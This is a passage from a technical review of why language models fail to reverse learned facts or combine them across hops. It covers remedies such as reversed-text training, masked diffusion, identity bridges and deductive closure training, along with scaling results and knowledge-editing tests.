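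Both groups of researchers used the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of descriptions for which the model produced the correct name after seeing only sentences that put the name first. The two groups scored answers slightly differently.

| Remedy | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text, names kept whole | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 89.7 |
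| Reversed text, random segments | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 99.0 |
| Blank infilling | GLM-2B | 0 | 88.0 |
| Blank infilling | GLM-10B | 0 | 74.0 |
| BICO | Llama 7B | 0 | 68.3 |
| BICO | Llama 13B | 0 | 71.7 |

Description-first facts are harder to reverse because the answer to the reversed question is a whole description. Training on text reversed in random segments raised accuracy from 4% to 70%, but reversing the text while keeping names whole raised it only to 6%. Blank infilling and BICO also failed on these facts. BICO made the correct descriptions more probable, but rarely probable enough for the model to write them out. A remedy seems to work best when it trains the model to produce the kind of phrase that the reversed question asks for.

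### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models are language models that write by filling in blanks in any order. They learn to recover randomly hidden tokens in their training texts. Several groups have found that the reversal curse affects these models less than ordinary ones, and the usual explanation is that they train on gaps with text on both sides.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this explanation is incomplete. A masked model trained on "A is B" learns to fill the gap in "___ is B". To answer a reversed question, it must fill the gap in "B is ___". The missing word is A in both cases, but B is now on the other side of the gap, so training on one arrangement might not help with the other.

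They analysed a one-layer model in which B contributes

α · Y

to the score for A. Y measures how strongly B supports A, regardless of where the two appear, and α measures how much attention the gap pays to B. Training on "___ is B" increases Y. The reversed question uses the same Y, so it benefits too, as long as the model still pays attention to B in its new position. In terms of the toy memory, the masked model has stored a bᵀ as well as b aᵀ.

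Jeon and colleagues tested this account on small models that saw pairs of symbols in only one order. The masked models answered 34–56% of reversed questions correctly, depending on sequence length, while an ordinary one-layer model answered none correctly. How a model represented word order also mattered, as the theory predicts. With sequences of 10 and 20 tokens, models whose position information affected only attention scored 43% and 56%, though one such scheme reached nearly 100%. Models that also mixed position information into the stored content scored 12% and 28%, presumably because what they learned about B in one position applied less well in another.

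LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, behaved similarly. During fine-tuning on facts about parents and children in one order, the probability of the correct answer to the reversed question rose steadily but stayed below the probability in the forward direction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also notes that access to text on both sides of a masked token doesn't eliminate reversal failures in these models. An architecture may be able to represent the reverse link even if a particular round of training doesn't enable the model to retrieve it from the reverse question.

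### One stored fact or two

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigates whether models trained with gaps learn a single fact that they can recall in either direction, or two separate facts, one for each.

Two remedies have been compared with ordinary next-word training. In masked language modelling, the model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides of them. Masked fine-tuning works with ordinary left-to-right models. It puts a copy of the sentence with some tokens hidden before the full sentence, and trains the model to produce the full sentence. The model therefore has to recover a name hidden in the copy from the words around it.

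The training data stated many facts in both directions, to teach the models that the relations were reversible. The researchers then tested the models on the reverse of facts that had appeared only in the forward direction. The simplest dataset had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and its training data included both directions of every fact except 200, which lacked the reverse. The other datasets included comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the invented celebrities. Models trained in the ordinary way scored close to 0% on every dataset, even with thousands of reversed examples in the training data, while models trained with either remedy scored much higher.

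Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training but never hid the source entity, which comes first in the forward fact and is the answer to the reversed question. The models still had to recover the other parts of the sentence.

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
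| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The important results are in the last column. Seeing both sides of a sentence didn't help unless the models also had to produce the source. On the simple dataset, masked fine-tuning had at least some success whenever the source was sometimes hidden, but masked language modelling worked reliably only when the researchers hid both the source and the target. Practice at producing the source was therefore necessary but not always enough. The first two columns don't show which remedy is better on the word-based datasets, because the researchers tested the remedies on different pre-trained models.

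Another test supports the same point without any reversal. A masked model was trained on forward facts with the target always visible, so it used the target only as a clue for predicting the other words. When tested on predicting the target in the ordinary forward direction, it scored 0%. It failed even though the full fact had appeared many times in training, because it had never had to predict the target.

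To see how the models stored the two directions of a fact, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states from which the models produce their answers. The state for a reversed fact was far from the state for its forward version, and in the masked language model it was about as far away as the state for an unrelated fact. They also looked for a consistent shift that turns any forward fact into its reverse, using a linear classifier to distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between that fact and some other fact. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from differences between unrelated facts. In the masked language model, it mainly confused reversals with differences between facts about the same source.

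The researchers conclude that both remedies probably store the forward and reverse directions as separate entries. The evidence about internal states is suggestive at best. The distances are averages over 20 facts, and the researchers acknowledge that a linear test would miss a more complicated rule for reversing facts. The two states also have to produce different answers, so we would expect some distance between them even if the model draws on a common store. The experiments on what the models had to predict are more convincing because success disappeared when the training was changed.

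This is compatible with the account of masked diffusion models. Jeon and colleagues found that these models use the same stored link to complete "___ is B" and "B is ___", but in both cases they retrieve A from B. They also have to learn a different link to retrieve B from A.

### Reversing facts without training on the reverse

Two remedies come closer to making a model infer the reverse. Ma and colleagues add sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call identity bridges. They prove that their one-layer transformer, when trained on these sentences and the forward facts, scores the right answer to a reversed question highest. The proof keeps the earlier assumptions and also assumes that the identity relation's vector is zero.

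The toy memory shows how empty sentences could do this. Store the forward link and the two identities, and let x be the strength of the reverse link:

M = b aᵀ + a aᵀ + b bᵀ + x a bᵀ.

The training examples don't determine x, but gradient descent in networks like this one tends towards matrices with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which roughly measures a matrix's complexity. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of M is √(4 + (1 − x)²), which falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. The simplest matrix that fits the examples therefore includes the reverse link. Without the identities, the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when the reverse link is missing. A full model must also use the relation to determine whether the answer is a or b.

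The method's results depend on the wording of the training sentences and the length of the names. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on 100 randomly matched couples. Sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help, and the model often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. They had to use sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times to raise accuracy from zero to about 50%. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long.

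The successful wording is interesting because it supplies the premises for a valid inference:

husband(Alice) = Bob
wife(husband(Alice)) = Alice
therefore wife(Bob) = Alice.

This is the substitution of identicals, the same inference that a two-hop question requires. No training sentence leads from Bob to Alice, so the model didn't just memorise the conclusion. Alice does appear as an answer, which is consistent with what Coda-Forno and colleagues found. The model misses half of the conclusions, but guessing among 100 wives would get only about 1% right.

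Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found the best evidence of a general rule. They trained models from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was, though the models could infer these facts from statements about sons, daughters, husbands and wives. They varied the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small and discourages memorisation. With little weight decay, all the models failed. With more, some reached nearly perfect accuracy, while others that differed only in their random starting point still failed.

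In a successful model, each relation behaved like a matrix, and transposing the matrix for "husband" gave one that worked for "wife". The toy memory lacks this operation. Kim and colleagues also changed individual facts, for example by giving a woman a different husband. Successful models usually updated the related facts, such as the new husband's wife and children. The other models learned the new husband but almost never updated anything else.

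These families were unusually simple, with only eight relations, and everyone in a family shared a surname. The question included that surname, so the model only had to choose a first name. Kim and colleagues say they don't know whether large models trained on ordinary text develop the same structure. But the experiment does show that next-word training can produce a model that reverses facts by a rule.

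### Does closure require a rule?

A model that learns "A is B" and, through some remedy, also stores "B is A" as a second fact will answer both questions correctly without deriving one answer from the other. Such a remedy changes what the model believes but doesn't give it a rule of inference. Lv and colleagues make this objection to training on reversed text, which they say only encourages memorisation. The results of Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the objection also applies to training with gaps.

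One can reply that closure doesn't require a rule, because it depends only on which beliefs a believer has, not on how it acquired or stores them. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge this view. Their successful models reversed a fact only when the relation changed accordingly, so they didn't just associate the two entities. A model that had learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". One could therefore say that the models' behaviour generalises, and that whether they use one memory or two is "an implementation debate". Dennett's behavioural test for belief would support this.

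This reply is right about a fixed set of beliefs. If a model reliably gives both answers, it would be strange to say that it doesn't believe the second just because it stored that one separately. People may well store familiar facts separately in each direction too.

A closed believer also has to stay closed when it learns something new, since K + p contains every consequence of p. The GLM models had trained on blank infilling from the start, but when Lv and colleagues taught them new facts by next-word prediction, the models reversed 0% of those facts. Their earlier training may have helped with older facts, but it hadn't given them a way to reverse the new ones. The models that failed in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem with corrections. They accepted the new fact but kept the consequences of the old one.

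A developer could avoid this by applying the remedy to everything the model ever learns, including corrections. If the remedy worked every time, the model would meet the behavioural standard for reversal without any rule. Storage is practical for reversal because each fact has only one reverse, but two-hop conclusions are so much more numerous that storing each one would soon become impractical.

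## Whether the two failures shrink as models grow

Many weaknesses of language models have disappeared as the models have grown, but whether the compositionality gap and the reversal curse are disappearing too depends on what "growing" means. A developer can train several models on similar data with different numbers of weights, as Meta does with its Llama families. It can release a new generation, which usually changes the size, data and training method together. It can also let a model do more computation before it answers, usually by having it write out a chain of thought.

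Comparing models within a family comes closest to isolating the effect of size. But anyone deciding how far to trust next year's model needs to know how the two failures change from one generation to the next, and whether the model will be allowed to reason in writing.

### More weights within one family

Press and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the compositionality gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew. The larger versions answered more two-hop questions correctly, but they also knew more of the single facts. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 200 of 1,000 two-hop questions, a large one knows both for 600, and each misses 40% of the questions whose facts it knows. The small model then answers 120 questions correctly and the large one 360. Accuracy triples, but someone who checks that the model knows both facts and assumes it can combine them is still wrong 40% of the time.

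Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, found a similar split inside the models. They gave Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They measured the first hop by using the logit lens at the end of the song's title to get the probability of the first token of Wonder's name. Then they replaced the song with "Thriller", or "the singer" with "a plagiarist", and counted how often the name was more probable with the original prompt, which would be 50% of the time by chance. The 7B model reached 71% for changes of song and 63% for changes of relation at its best layers, and larger models did better.

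To test the second hop, they artificially strengthened the model's internal signal for Stevie Wonder. If the model was using that signal, its predictions should have moved closer to those it makes after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in about 60% of cases, where chance would again give 50%. Both hops worked together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The success rates for the second hop and for both hops together stayed roughly constant as the models grew, unlike the rate for the first hop.

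The researchers suggest that this might reflect a fundamental limitation of the architecture or of pre-training, but three models from one family are weak evidence for that. Their method also tracks only one narrow route through the network, so they expect it to miss some latent reasoning, and it doesn't measure whether the model answered correctly. Still, the result fits the cases Biran and colleagues found in which models identified the bridge entity but then failed to use it.

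The best direct measurement of the gap by size contradicts the 2022 claim. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a wide range of models on four tasks, with 100 examples of each:

- translating a word's opposite into Spanish
- adding 100 to a number and doubling the result
- naming the capital of the country where a park is located
- giving the birth year of a book's author

The Llama 3 models had to answer immediately after seeing ten worked examples. Their compositionality gap fell from 72% with 1 billion weights to 39% with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, the gap fell from 74% with 1 billion weights to 49% with 32 billion.

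The improvements shrank as the models grew, and there was none between Llama 3 70B and 405B. This last comparison isolates the effect of size less well than the others, because the 405B model was the instruction-tuned version. Each figure was also based on at most 400 questions, and fewer after excluding those whose hops the model couldn't answer, so an improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

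The fall in the gap probably overstates how much better larger models are at combining facts, since they also recall facts more reliably. Suppose the smallest Llama 3 model recalls a fact 80% of the time after getting it right once, and the largest does so 98% of the time. The observed gaps of 72% and 39% would then mean that, when it recalls both facts, the small model combines them successfully about 44% of the time and the large one about 64%. Composition would have improved by 20 points, instead of the 33 points that the gaps suggest. Larger models may also have memorised more shortcuts. On SOCRATES, a dataset that filters out most shortcuts, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

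The gap may also be biased in the other direction. It counts only questions whose component facts the model knows. A large model knows more obscure facts, so its gap includes questions that are left out of a small model's. If obscure facts are harder to combine, the gap will understate the large model's progress. Comparing models of different sizes on a fixed set of questions whose hops they all know reliably would remove most of this uncertainty, but nobody seems to have done so.

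The gap shrinks with model size for facts from ordinary training, though growth alone seems unlikely to close it. There is no sign that it shrinks for facts a model has learned separately in fine-tuning. When Balesni and colleagues taught models pairs of synthetic facts, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B both performed at chance level on two-hop questions they had to answer immediately. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but it was far more capable than Llama 3 8B.

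### When both premises are in the prompt

Small models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens of text. Some were transformers, and others replaced attention with a running memory of fixed size. He gave them what he calls "arguably the simplest two-hop question", a prompt of seven short sentences. Three sentences state the birth years of three people. Three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asks for the birth year of one of these other people. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

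Allen-Zhu tested 24 combinations of architecture and size, and 22 of them scored within five points of guessing. The other two, the transformers with 8 billion weights, scored about 50%. If a model guesses whenever it fails to follow the link from one person to the other, a score of 50% means it follows the link only a quarter of the time. This advantage mostly disappeared when he scattered 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences.

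All 24 combinations could do the single step, correctly reporting one person's birth year at least 99% of the time when a similar prompt stated five people's. The models also knew much more as they grew. The ordinary transformer's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, rose from 44.5 with 1.3 billion weights to 60.6 with 8 billion. So a model can gain a great deal of knowledge from extra weights before it gains much ability to join two stated facts.

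This is evidence that models gain the ability late rather than never. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 times as many tokens as these 8B models, and Allen-Zhu deliberately tested his models before the later training that developers use to teach reasoning. Larger commercial models do far better when the facts are in the prompt.

### Newer generations

The best evidence on newer models comes from Greenblatt (2026), *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post. A typical question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that the number is 43, add it to 1900, and recall who won in 1943, without writing out any reasoning. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if the model wrote any reasoning before it.

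Some prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in 2025.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
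| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

These accuracies don't measure the compositionality gap directly, but they put limits on it. Gemini 3 Pro missed 40% of the two-hop questions with filler. It may have lacked one of the facts for some of them, so its gap is probably no more than 40%. GPT-4 surely lacked some facts too, but even if it knew both hops for only half of the questions, it missed about 80% of that half. The gap on these questions has therefore shrunk by roughly half or more in less than three years.

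Shortcuts are unlikely to explain this. Greenblatt joined facts that have little to do with each other, and few texts are likely to connect technetium with the 1943 chemistry prize. He also used question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. And he left out descriptions that work almost like names. Andrew Johnson, for example, is so often introduced as "the 17th US president" that asking for the 17th president's birthday is nearly a one-hop question. These precautions are still weaker protection than the filtering behind SOCRATES, because nobody outside the companies can search these models' training data.

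The bridge in most of these questions is a number or a year. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of 2024, combined facts linked by a year less than 7% of the time, so Gemini's 60% suggests real progress on this kind of question. The comparison is inexact, partly because the datasets differ and Greenblatt gave the models worked examples.

Some of Gemini's lead over Opus 4 comes from knowing more facts. The lead fell from 29 points to one on a smaller set of questions about US states and chemical elements, which Greenblatt chose because the facts seemed better known. Gemini scored 53% and Opus 4 scored 52%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes the change to Gemini's much better recall of facts about award winners, which the smaller set left out.

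There is also a small risk that Gemini's scores are too high. Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the start of each response to make the model answer immediately, and he marked an answer wrong if it came with any reasoning. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. The near-chance scores on four-hop questions support his estimate, because hidden reasoning would probably have let the model solve many of those too.

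A newer model isn't always better at latent reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, which scored 31%. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, so its compositionality gap must be around 70% or more, meaning it missed most of the conclusions even when it got the premises right. Opus 4.5 is cheaper to use than Opus 4, which might mean it's smaller, but Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes.

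### Parallel and sequential lookups

Greenblatt's post also settles Leo Gao's January 2023 prediction that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao proposed two questions as tests. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The other asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

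Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered the uranium question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the cube question, Gemini was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were wrong every time. Greenblatt concludes that Gao's prediction was wrong. That seems fair, but the difference between the two questions is more interesting.

Greenblatt wrote larger sets of questions like these. When the answer was just the sum of two facts, Gemini got 89.0% right and Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. When the model then had to name the element whose atomic number was that sum, the scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. The two lookups in a sum don't depend on each other, so a model can do both at the same time and add the results. Naming the element takes another lookup, which can't start until the sum is available. The question about Lennon's spouse also requires one lookup to finish before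 the next can start.

The newest models in these tests still have trouble using one result to retrieve the next from their weights. The trouble largely disappears when retrieval is easy. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem and the tables several times. It then followed two and three links perfectly, and four links more than 75% of the time. He points out that this requires no knowledge, only exact string matching. Still, Opus 4.5 did far better than Allen-Zhu's small models, whose answers were near-random.

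The literature doesn't yet fully reflect these results. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the gap between recall and composition as persistent, citing Press and colleagues. They are right that the gap still exists, but newer generations of models have narrowed it. Google and Anthropic have released several more models since Greenblatt's tests, and the gap may have shrunk further in those.

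### More computation before the answer

Letting a model reason in writing helps much more than making it larger. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions correctly, leaving a gap of about 3%. It scored above 95% at every number of hops, including four, where no model did much better than chance without reasoning. GPT-4o improved similarly on SOCRATES, to 92.8%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found a smaller compositionality gap in reasoning models than in ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. Each reasoning model could use up to 2,000 tokens to reason.

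Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o and o4-mini are different models, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about them to explain the improvement. The DeepSeek comparison is closer to a controlled test because R1 and V3 share a base model, but R1's training changed more than the length of its answers.

The remaining gap of 18% or 31% is surprisingly large, since other tests with written reasoning left 3% to 7%. The format of the questions may be partly responsible. The models were given a book and had to produce a year, with only the ten examples to show which year was wanted. Many words also have several good opposites. For "bogus", the expected answer was the Spanish for "authentic", so a model that reasoned its way to the Spanish for "genuine" would have been marked wrong even though it combined the two steps correctly. If this happened often, part of the remaining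 gap comes from the scoring. This is compatible with Khandelwal and Pavlick's conclusion that reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the gap entirely.

Filler adds computation without adding readable reasoning. It raised the two-hop scores of both Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro by 14 points, and repeating the question several times worked about as well. Unlike a chain of thought, filler is fixed before the model starts to answer, so the bridge entity never appears in the text as input for another lookup.

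Filler doesn't give the model more layers either. If the model identifies the bridge entity in layer 20, later positions can only use that result from layer 21 onwards, however many positions there are. Filler adds more positions where the model can work in parallel, perhaps on several possible answers at once. It isn't clear why this helps so much with a sequential task. But because it does, a single "no reasoning" score can understate what a model can infer in one forward pass, since a long prompt may accidentally provide similar room for computation.

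### The reversal curse

Size made no visible difference to reversal in the models tested so far. The GPT-3 models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights, a 500-fold difference. If the larger ones had learned the reversed facts even faintly, they should have given correct names higher probabilities than random ones, but they didn't. Llama 1 models with up to 30 billion weights also failed on reversed instructions, and chat models with up to 70 billion weights failed on open questions about the invented celebrities.

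By contrast, Llama 3's composition gap fell by almost half between the smallest and largest models. A likely reason is that larger models get at least some practice from ordinary text in building on facts they have retrieved themselves, but when text states a fact in only one order, a model of any size gets no practice in recalling it in the other.

It's harder to say whether newer generations still have the reversal curse. A brief literature search found no test of reversal that compares sizes or generations among models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is an April 2026 study by Coda-Forno and colleagues, which varied what the models had to predict in training but not their size. If the largest current models also need practice at producing the source entity, making models larger won't remove the curse by itself. That is an extrapolation, though, and the latest evidence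 on large commercial models is several generations old.

Testing a new model on famous people wouldn't show whether it is better at reversing facts. Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer became the standard illustration of the reversal curse in 2023, so later training data almost certainly contains many sentences that name her first and him second. A new model that answers correctly may have seen the answer in training. The same is true of facts that nobody has used as an example. Developers train each generation on more text, and some of it has been rewritten by another language model, as some of the web pages in Allen-Zhu's training data were. Rewriting probably puts some facts in both orders. Newer models could therefore answer more reversed questions correctly without being any better at reversing a fact that their training data states in only one order.

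A proper test would repeat Berglund and colleagues' experiment with invented celebrities on a series of recent models, again comparing the probabilities of correct and random names. The design is public and needs only a few thousand short documents. Some models can be fine-tuned only through a company's interface, and companies don't always provide access to these probabilities.

There is also little evidence on whether more computation before the answer helps with reversal. It probably helps less than with composition. In a two-hop question, each written step starts from something already in the text, so the model always recalls facts in the direction it has practised. If its training text named Daphne Barrington before her film, "A Journey Through Time", the model has to recall the fact in reverse when asked who directed the film. It could list possible directors and recall what each of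 them made, but this works only if the list includes Barrington. The list might be short for a famous person, but a longer chain of thought may not help the model find one of thousands of people in a company's records.

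## Deriving consequences when asked, or adding them in training

Suppose a model has learned a million entities and ten facts about each, such as a person's birthplace, spouse and employer. That makes 10 million single facts. If each fact leads to one other entity with ten facts of its own, there are 100 million two-hop consequences and a billion three-hop ones. In general, N entities with k relations each have N·kⁿ consequences of n hops.

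These figures overcount chains, because some relations don't apply to some entities (a city has no spouse) and some chains lead back to where they started. They also leave out other kinds of consequences. For example, the birth dates of a million people determine who is older in about 500 billion pairs.

A developer could probably add the two-hop consequences to the training text. They would take up 60 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per statement and 30 paraphrases of each, and models now train on trillions. But each further hop multiplies the total by ten, so five-hop consequences would take up 60 trillion tokens, about four times as much text as Llama 3.1 8B trained on. A closed set contains consequences of every length, so no training set could include them all.

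The developer can therefore have the model derive consequences when someone asks for them, train it on the consequences people are most likely to need, or do both.

### Writing the bridge entity down

A chain of thought splits one hard lookup into two easy ones, because once the model writes down the bridge entity, the second lookup can start from that entity's name, as in training. Every lookup still has to succeed. If each works 95% of the time, a two-hop answer is right about 90% of the time and a ten-hop answer about 60%.

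The benefit could come from having the words in the text, or just from carrying the result back to the model's early layers. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, built a system that only carries the result back. Every few tokens, as the model reads a question, a small extra module takes the model's internal state near the top layer and writes a short thought, such as the name of a bridge entity. Another module compresses the thought into vectors and adds them to the representations of the next tokens near the bottom layer. The thought is never added to the text, so the prompt doesn't get longer.

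Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to answer two-hop questions in several ways. In one version of the experiment, the fine-tuning data contained the necessary facts, and in the other, the researchers chose questions to fit the facts already stored in the model.

| Method | Facts in the fine-tuning data | Facts the model already knew | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.5% | 31.9% | 1.9–2.0× |
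| Chain of thought | 54.8% | 43.1% | 1× |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% | 1.2× |
| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% | 1.1–1.2× |

Thinking States matched chain of thought, so the bridge entity doesn't have to appear in the model's text as long as it gets back to the early layers. Coconut also feeds intermediate results back, but as vectors that don't have to correspond to words, and it did little better than answering immediately. Putting the bridge entity into words may matter more than the extra computation, although Coconut may also have done worse because it is harder to train.

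Even with a chain of thought, the model answered only 43.1% of the questions about facts it supposedly knew. If the two lookups in each question fail independently, a recall rate of 66% per fact would explain this. Writing the steps down removes the problem of joining facts, but it doesn't help when the model fails to recall one of them.

### Listing candidates for a reversed fact

Written steps help less with reversal, because the useful first step would be to write the name the question asks for. The model could instead list candidates, such as possible directors of "A Journey Through Time", and recall what each directed.

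This kind of checking works fairly well when someone else supplies the list. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could usually pick the right invented celebrity, such as Daphne Barrington, from four names.

Producing the list is harder. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same invented celebrities. They then gave it a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names, without showing it the names. The correct name almost never had the highest probability, although guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Whatever the description, the model always gave higher probabilities to names that had come after a description in training. If asked to list directors, a model like this would probably list people whose names it had been trained to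 produce and leave out Barrington.

Longer lists are more likely to include her but need more accurate checks. If the model accepts 1% of the wrong candidates, a list of 1,000 will produce about ten false directors. At 20 tokens per candidate, checking that list also takes 20,000 tokens for a single reversed fact. The method should work best when the candidates form a small set that the model can recite, such as the chemical elements or the US presidents. There seems to be no published test of it on facts that a model learned in one direction only.

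### Reasoning from facts in the prompt

Models reverse facts much better when the facts are in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed this with a single sentence placed just before the question, where the model could copy the answer. Lampinen and colleagues made the test harder by putting the entire training set in the prompt. Gemini then had to find the relevant sentence, and it still reversed the facts almost perfectly.

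Reasoning from the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The advantage was large on syllogisms, which join two premises. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", for example, the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning scored somewhat above chance on syllogisms, perhaps because some valid conclusions look like their premises.

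Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with nonsense words. In the hardest test, the documents said only which larger category a category belonged to, like learning that a dog is a mammal and nothing else about dogs. The model had to infer everything that followed from this, and having the documents in the prompt barely helped. So a model can have all the premises in its prompt and still miss many of their consequences.

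Fine-tuning alone did slightly better than chance on reversals in this larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts may have helped. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may get to "eagles are a type of bird" by association, even if it doesn't infer it logically.

Prompt length also limits this approach. For the largest datasets, the researchers included only an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts worsened the model's performance. The 10 million facts in the opening example would take about 200 million tokens, so someone would first have to select the relevant ones.

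### Training on consequences

A model that reasons well from a prompt can also write its own training data. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) defines a closed model as one that is both coherent and complete. A model is coherent if the statements to which it gives high probability are logically compatible. It is complete if, whenever it gives high probability to P and P implies Q, it also gives high probability to Q.

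This adapts B = Cn(B) to probabilities, but their definition of completeness covers only conclusions drawn from a single premise. A model could meet this definition and still give low probability to every conclusion that depends on two separate beliefs.

Their method starts from a seed statement and has four steps:

1. The model writes statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it.
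2. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true.
3. A program finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false, on the condition that a true seed makes all its implications true and all its contradictions false.
4. Fine-tuning trains the model on the statements labelled true.

The model might give a probability of 10% to the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", 30% to the implication that the UK is famous for country music, and 90% to the contradiction that country music originated in the United States. If the seed is true, the only consistent labelling has probability 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003. If the seed is false, the best labelling has probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567. The program therefore rejects the seed. A developer who wants to teach the model a new fact can instead fix the seed as true, and the program keeps the implication and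 discards the contradiction.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on reversal with Llama 2 7B. After ordinary fine-tuning on who celebrities' parents are, the model could name the child from the parent 2.2% of the time. Fine-tuning with the added implications raised this to 48.3% but lowered accuracy in the original direction from 95.3% to 87.9%. Reversal accuracy rose much less on two sets of facts that paired people with descriptions, from 3.7% to 10.7% and from 3.0% to 15.7%.

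Lampinen and colleagues did far better on the invented celebrities with a similar method, almost matching their results with the facts in the prompt. Their test was easier, because the model only had to favour the right name out of four, while Llama 2 had to write the answer exactly. Their instructions to the model also included examples of reversed statements. Akyürek and colleagues deliberately used general instructions and remarked that tailored ones could trivially reproduce the test questions. So the improvement probably depends a good deal on telling the model which consequences to write. With such instructions, the method is close to training on reversed text, except that the model writes the reversals.

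Lampinen and colleagues also had a model read the whole training set and write out the consequences of each document in light of the others. Fine-tuning on both the documents and these consequences often gave better results than having the facts in the prompt, though not on the categories with a single stated fact. The original documents already implied everything the model added, so the additions contained no new information and only made existing information easier to retrieve.

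### Changing one fact

Stored consequences go out of date when the facts behind them change. In the opening example, the average fact belongs to 20 two-hop chains and 300 three-hop chains, so many conclusions change when it does. Checking whether a model's conclusions change with the fact is a good test of whether the model derives them or has stored them.

Researchers run the test with knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a trained model. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions of two to four hops whose answers should change after an edit. One question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. The original answer is Emeryville, where Pixar is based. The edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, his employer, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing.

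The researchers used only chains in which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could state every fact. Before any edits, it answered 40.5% of the joined questions, a compositionality gap of about 60%. The researchers then edited it with ROME, which finds the layer where a model stores a fact and changes the weights there. After the edits, GPT-J could state all the facts in 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the joined questions, which widened the gap to at least 91%. Written reasoning raised its accuracy to 19.9%, about half of the 39.5% it had scored with written reasoning before the edits.

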